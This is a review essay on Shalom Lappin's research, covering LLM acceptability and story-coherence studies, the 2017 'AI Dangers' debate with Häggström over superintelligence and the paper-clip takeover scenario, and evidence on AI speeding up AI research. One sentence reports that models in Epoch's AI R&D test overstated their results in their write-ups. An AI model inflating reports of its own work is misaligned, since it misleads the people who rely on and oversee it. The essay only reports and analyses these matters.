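Lappin and Lau joined Hyewon Jang, Nikolai Ilinykh and Sharid Loáiciga at CLASP, the Gothenburg centre, to repeat the experiment with pictures in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts* (Jang, Ilinykh et al., 2026). They took 75 sentences from news, books and Wikipedia and made 225 damaged versions by translating them into Czech, French or German and back. Most of the originals dated from 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People and models rated each sentence alone, after a relevant picture or after an irrelevant one. To make sure they looked at the picture, people first had to name the most prominent object in it.

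The pictures barely changed people's ratings. The damaged sentences averaged 1.96 without a picture, 2.02 after a relevant one and 1.94 after an irrelevant one. However, relevant pictures slightly raised the ratings of the worst sentences.

Four of the seven models predicted the human ratings well. The table gives their correlations when asked directly for a rating.

| Model | No picture | Relevant picture | Irrelevant picture |
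|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

These correlations measure whether a model puts sentences in the same order as people, so they can be high even when the ratings themselves differ greatly. GPT-4o mostly gave ratings near the top or bottom of the scale, while InternVL3-8B mostly gave 2s and 3s. Pictures pulled the ratings of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B towards the middle, much as text had done to people's ratings in 2020. They pushed InternVL3-8B's ratings away from the middle, which Jang and colleagues could not explain.

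Jang and colleagues suggest that people can set a picture aside when they judge a sentence but find it harder to ignore text, which they process in the same way as the sentence, while models use everything in their input. This is plausible, but the contrast between text and pictures rests on two experiments with different sentences and raters. The effect of context on models also varies considerably. *Assessing the Effect of Context in Multi-domain Acceptability Judgment* (2026) likewise reports that context can change LLMs' ratings by amounts that depend on the model and the subject matter.

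### Comparing stories

Acceptability concerns single sentences, but a text made up of natural sentences can still be incoherent. *Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which Lappin also co-wrote, compares stories by people and by models based on 60 sequences of film images. People had already written a story for each sequence. The researchers gave the same images and nearly the same instructions to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, InternVL3-78B, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Scout, each of which produced 60 stories.

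Programs then scored every story on five measures: how far it kept referring to the same few things, how varied the links between its parts were (such as cause or sequence in time), how often it changed topic, how consistently it kept mentioning its characters, and how well those mentions matched the pictures. The overall score is the average of the five.

| Measure | People | Range of the five models |
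|---|---|---|
| Repeated reference | 0.77 | 0.58–0.73 |
| Variety of links | 0.46 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Changes of topic | 0.43 | 0.26–0.38 |
| Persistence of characters | 0.39 | 0.08–0.38 |
| Match with pictures | 0.45 | 0.15–0.58 |
| Overall | 0.50 | 0.32–0.46 |

People scored significantly higher overall than every model. With a different average, which penalises uneven results more heavily, they still came first, but their lead was significant only over Claude and Llama. GPT-4o scored significantly higher on matching the pictures than people, who often went beyond what the images showed.

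The scores may not measure coherence as a reader would understand it. No readers judged the stories, and a story earns points for changing topic, although too many changes would make it harder to follow. Length may also affect the scores. The models' stories averaged 177 words and the human ones 76, and the measure of repeated reference falls as a story mentions more separate things, which longer stories tend to do.

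A second round of the study gives some idea of how much length matters. Ilinykh and colleagues paid people to write new stories from more detailed instructions, which they also gave to the models. The human stories now averaged 165 words, and their score for repeated reference dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, close to GPT-4o's 0.66. People still had the highest overall score, 0.48, just ahead of GPT-4o's 0.46. The researchers had also dropped six of the 60 sequences because a program classified at least one human story in each as probably AI-generated. This precaution may have removed some genuine human stories that resembled the models' work, which would make the remaining difference look larger.

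The researchers also measured how predictable the stories were, and three of the models predicted the human stories less well than the machine-written ones. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin 2026) treats this result and the coherence scores together as possible support for the intuition that human writing is more original and reflects deeper understanding. The predictability result is weak evidence for that. Language models write by choosing words to which they assign high probability, so other models trained on similar text will predict their output easily. Text can also be hard to predict without being original, as a random list of words would be.

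### Similar performance, different processing

Lappin counts this research as support for his conclusion that LLMs process language differently from people, even when the models do as well or better. Some of his best evidence comes from grammatical agreement. In "the students enrolled in the program submit a final project", the verb agrees with "students", not the nearer noun "program". In 2017 he and Jean-Philippe Bernardy found that the neural networks of the time made more errors as more nouns came between subject and verb, and people also find such sentences harder. But in 2024 Andrew Lampinen showed that a large model given just two examples did better than people on almost all the complicated sentences he tried. Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen attribute such results to memory, because an LLM has perfect access to every earlier word in its input, while people forget and have to be selective.

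This conclusion makes the 2016 argument harder to sustain. Lau, Clark and Lappin had suggested that people's knowledge of grammar may be probabilistic, since probabilistic models predict their judgements. If a model can match those judgements by different means, its accuracy is weak evidence of how people make them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues add that probability and grammaticality are different things, so even what a model has learned about grammar is hard to infer from its probabilities. Lappin now leaves open whether grammaticality comes in degrees.

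This problem affects his case against nativism less. Showing that inborn knowledge of grammar is unnecessary requires a program that learns from the kind of evidence children have, though not necessarily in the same way. The acceptability experiments only partly meet that condition. Their models learned from adult writing rather than speech to children, and the later ones were trained on far more text than any child hears. But children can see what people are talking about and get responses when they speak, and the 2016 models had neither advantage. A fairer test would give a program roughly the words and experiences of a young child and see which parts of grammar it learned.

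## From language models to the dangers of AI

Lappin first wrote about the dangers of AI with Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. In January 2015, eight months before Lappin took up a post there himself, researchers and prominent technologists published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The signatories mentioned "potential pitfalls" but were mostly optimistic. News outlets still presented the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines, as Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* complained.

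The two colleagues held a joint seminar on the subject in May 2016 and published an article with the same title, *AI Dangers* (Dubhashi and Lappin 2017), the following February. They likewise blamed the media for turning the letter into doomsday scenarios. But they acknowledged that some serious writers did expect disaster, and they devoted most of the article to answering them. These writers included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers who wrote *Here Be Dragons* (2016).

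### The argument of 2017

The oldest idea they discuss comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about self-improving machines. These would correct their own defects and write their own programs until they produced superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in almost every cognitive domain. Writers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil call this the singularity and think it inevitable. They point to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and expect AI to advance in the same way.

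Dubhashi and Lappin answered that Moore's law describes hardware, which will eventually reach physical limits. A faster chip runs a program faster but does not make it more intelligent, and progress in AI had come in irregular bursts. But they also attributed recent advances to greater processing power and larger collections of data, so hardware mattered more than their objection implies. Later language models improved largely because companies trained bigger networks on more text with more chips.

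According to the article, neural networks had recently become much better at recognising speech and objects in pictures, but each did one narrow task. Most learned from examples that people had labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". None could do the complex reasoning that more general learning requires, and none improved itself in the way Good had imagined.

The point about labels soon became much weaker, because language models learn by predicting words in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, had published a similar article in the same issue. He and a reader, Myriam Abramson, disagreed about it in the journal's letters pages, though neither mentioned Dubhashi and Lappin. Abramson expected new methods to reduce the need for labelled data and lead towards software that could improve itself. Bundy replied that people too easily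 assume that a spectacular success in one narrow area will carry over to others.

Bostrom and Häggström made a subtler argument than Kurzweil's, using a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips as efficiently as possible. A capable enough machine might adopt other goals as a means to that one, such as using every available resource, including people, to make paper clips. A goal that looks harmless could therefore lead to human extinction.

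Dubhashi and Lappin complained that neither book engaged with existing AI. The real method closest to the imagined paper-clip machine was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The machine's reward would be the number of paper clips. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had used this method in programs that played Atari games and beat the world champion at Go, but its scientists agreed that the technology was still primitive for more complex tasks. Copying the human brain looked no more promising. Scientists had mapped nearly all the connections in a nematode worm's nervous system by 2006 but still understood little about how it worked.

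Dubhashi and Lappin concluded that much, if not all, of the case for extinction rested on "mere logical possibility". Supposing that superintelligence will appear involves no contradiction, but the same is true of many other disasters. They argued that before responding to a threat, people need an estimate of how likely it is and need to understand how it would come about. Scientists have both for climate change and for the gene-editing method CRISPR, but not for superintelligence. Dubhashi and Lappin did approve of research on making existing kinds of AI safe, and praised a 2016 paper on the subject whose lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic.

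They judged the probability of a singularity in the foreseeable future to be "exceedingly small". That is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI was too immature for anyone to assess its risks credibly, because nobody could then know that this risk was small.

Dubhashi and Lappin considered automation the real danger. They cited reports that up to half of the jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden could disappear within a few decades, a forecast they questioned much less than forecasts of superintelligence. They thought accountants, doctors and lawyers were at risk too, and expected the people who design and own the systems to grow richer than everyone else. Earlier technologies created new jobs for the workers they displaced, as when farm workers moved to factories, but Dubhashi and Lappin doubted that this would happen again because AI affects so many parts of the economy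 at once. They hoped that having people work alongside machines would save some jobs, but didn't expect it to save enough, and they wanted governments to start planning with computer scientists.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2017) responded on his blog the same month. The seminar had surprised him because the speakers spent much of it attacking his book and Bostrom's. But he noted that all three of them believed that intelligence comes from physical processes and that evolution had not produced the best possible brain, so superintelligence was possible in principle. They disagreed about whether people might build it within a century or so.

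Häggström considered two hypotheses, that superintelligence is too hard for people to achieve by 2100 except by extreme luck, and that it is within their reach by then. He saw no reason to presume either. He argued that Dubhashi and Lappin took the first for granted until someone disproved it by building a superintelligence, much as one might believe that all swans are white until someone finds a black one. He called this "vulgopopperianism", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who stressed that a single counterexample can refute a general claim. He wrote that an opponent could just as easily reverse the burden of proof and insist that superintelligence is achievable unless someone finds an insurmountable obstacle.

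The printed article is less open to this criticism than the seminar he described, because it gives reasons for doubt, such as the narrowness of existing systems. But those reasons concern the technology of 2016, so they support the view that superintelligence was not close but are weak evidence about what people might build by 2100. Dubhashi and Lappin had also written that most leading AI researchers agreed with them. When a commenter on the blog described a similar view as the position of computer scientists in general, Häggström pointed to surveys that showed this description was misleading.

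An argument with Dubhashi on Facebook had prompted the post. Someone had asked whether even a small chance of superintelligence deserved attention, given that human survival might depend on it. Dubhashi compared it to the chance that a black hole would appear at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong reasons to think CERN's collider was safe, but nobody had done the same for AI. Dubhashi then asked whether one had to calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before calling other things more pressing.

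That question has some merit, since nobody can investigate every imaginable disaster. But both sides already accepted that superintelligence was physically possible, and companies such as DeepMind were openly trying to build general AI, so the scenario was hardly arbitrary. Dubhashi gave these answers, and Lappin may not have agreed with all of them.

Eight years later, the two sides were no closer to agreement. In May 2025, Häggström (2025) said in a talk in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is the greatest question for humanity's fate"), that the handling of AI was even more urgent than climate change. Lappin's book setting such fears aside came out the following month.

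### Neither parrots nor general intelligence

By then the debate was largely about LLMs. Lappin criticised extreme views of them in *Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models* (2024), and again for a wider public in *Terminators and Parrots* (2025), an essay in the online magazine Quillette. He sees one extreme in a Google DeepMind report of April 2025, which described the arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2030 as plausible. He sees the other in the work of the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, who call LLMs "stochastic parrots" that do little more than return their training data.

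Lappin rejects the comparison with parrots because LLMs can do things they could not have copied. They translate languages that have little digital text, partly by transferring what they have learned from better-documented ones. They also produce proofs that human mathematicians had failed to find.

Lappin nevertheless denies that LLMs have general intelligence, which he thinks nobody can yet define. Alan Turing proposed a test instead of a definition, under which a machine counts as intelligent if someone exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Lappin doubts that this test is still useful now that LLMs write so fluently, but like Turing he looks for signs of intelligence in behaviour. By his account, a generally intelligent agent pursues goals, acts of its own volition, and plans rationally and efficiently across a wide range of domains, and LLMs meet only the first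 of these conditions. None of the conditions requires consciousness, which he treats as a separate matter.

Volition is the hardest of these to test, since it is unclear what behaviour would distinguish a volitional system from one that merely pursues goals. It also matters little to the danger Bostrom described, because the paper-clip machine needs a goal and the ability to plan but not a will of its own. Lappin's case against that danger therefore depends mostly on whether LLMs can plan and reason in unfamiliar situations.

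To find out, he relies on out-of-domain testing, which means testing a model on material that differs in kind from its training data. One set of experiments tested simple inferences, such as whether "some men are playing a sport" follows from a description of men playing soccer. BERT, one of the models that had predicted acceptability well, became much less accurate when the test examples differed substantially from its training examples. But in a later experiment with sentence pairs from computer science journals, a similar model, RoBERTa, scored 77 out of 100 and lost only about two points when tested on an unfamiliar branch of the subject. Non-experts scored 80 and experts 89.

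On planning, Lappin cites a 2025 study by Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, who gave several versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 three kinds of puzzle. The models had to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that connected points had different colours, find the shortest route through a set of places, and choose the best objects for a knapsack with a weight limit. No known method quickly solves every large puzzle of these kinds. The researchers also reworded the puzzles so that they no longer resembled the textbook versions.

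For comparison, they used a greedy program, which takes whatever looks best at each step and never undoes a choice. Suppose a knapsack can hold 10 kg. One object weighs 6 kg and is worth £70, and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth £50. A greedy program that ranks objects by value per kilo takes the 6 kg object first and then has no room for another. The best choice is the other two, which are worth £100 together.

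The models' accuracy fell quickly as the puzzles got bigger, and most versions did no better than the greedy program. The best was a version of GPT-4o that translated each puzzle into code and passed it to a separate solver. It beat the greedy program on the route and knapsack puzzles. Lappin concluded that LLMs are good at recognising patterns but have difficulty with general reasoning about the real world.

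This evidence only partly supports his conclusion. The graphs he reproduces show results for the textbook versions, so the decline comes from the size of the puzzles, not from unfamiliar wording. The researchers did not test people, who would probably also struggle with large puzzles of this kind. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations older than the leading models of late 2026.

Recent results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with his view. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day because of an error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The same month,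 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain problems, one of which is finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof.

The models could not have found these answers in their training data, because the problems were open. Such results are difficult to explain as pattern recognition without deeper reasoning. Lappin could reply that mathematics is only one domain. He had already listed new proofs among the achievements of LLMs in 2025 while denying that they reason generally. Proofs are also easier to check than most practical plans, so models are easier to train to find them. But his evidence that LLMs plan badly comes from models more than two years old, so it cannot show whether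 newer ones have the same weakness.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Self-improvement is also closer than it was in 2017, when Dubhashi and Lappin correctly wrote that no existing system improved itself in a loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

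Good's machines would do such research by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to this by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

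There therefore seems to be a kind of feedback loop in which AI helps researchers work faster and their research produces better AI. Epoch's results suggest that models still depend on people for some of the important ideas. This loop falls well short of what Good imagined, but it weakens one of the article's main reasons for thinking superintelligence is remote. After Häggström's post appeared, Dubhashi wrote that simple arguments about self-improving systems showed no understanding of the state of AI. Häggström replied that such arguments were about what might follow a breakthrough, possibly in the distant future.

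### The dangers Lappin considers real

Lappin gave a fuller account of present dangers in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution: Between Catastrophe and Utopia*. Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025) describes seven short chapters on the history of AI, how current systems work, their imagined and actual risks, and public policy. Lappin had presented the main ideas in three lectures that the university advertised under an earlier title for the book. He called the second "Dangers Imagined and Real", almost the same title as the 2017 article, but his list of real dangers had grown well beyond unemployment.

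One of the dangers Lappin identifies is monopoly. Technology companies produced 32 major machine-learning models in 2022 and universities only three, according to the publisher's summary, *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*. Lappin argues that this dominance lets companies direct research towards their commercial interests instead of the public good. He is also concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Training GPT-4 reportedly took about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as thousands of American households use in a year. Chip factories use large amounts of electricity and water, as well as toxic chemicals.

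Other dangers come from what AI systems produce. They can make biased decisions about patients, job applicants and people seeking financial services. They can also generate false stories and deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, recordings or videos. Lappin fears that people will find it so hard to tell fact from "malicious fiction" that they will lose the shared beliefs that hold a society together.

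Lappin thinks no single country has the resources or legal power to deal with the largest companies, so he proposes international regulation, possibly through trade agreements. Under his proposal, companies would need the consent of copyright holders before training AI on their work, and would have to compensate them and publish a list of the training material. He considers the companies' attempts to regulate themselves ineffective, so he also wants public rules that restrict disinformation and hate speech while protecting free expression.

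Lappin still expects automation to cause serious disruption, and he calls for large public investment in services and alternative employment. In another essay, according to its summary in Quillette, he argues that the digital revolution is not remaking the world the way the Industrial Revolution did.

International regulation would be the hardest of these proposals to carry out. Trade agreements could give smaller countries some influence over foreign technology companies, but only if the companies' home governments agreed to the terms. Regulators in a single large market could act sooner on copyright by requiring any company that sells AI there to disclose its training material. Neither measure depends on Lappin's doubts about superintelligence, so someone who shared Häggström's fears could support both.
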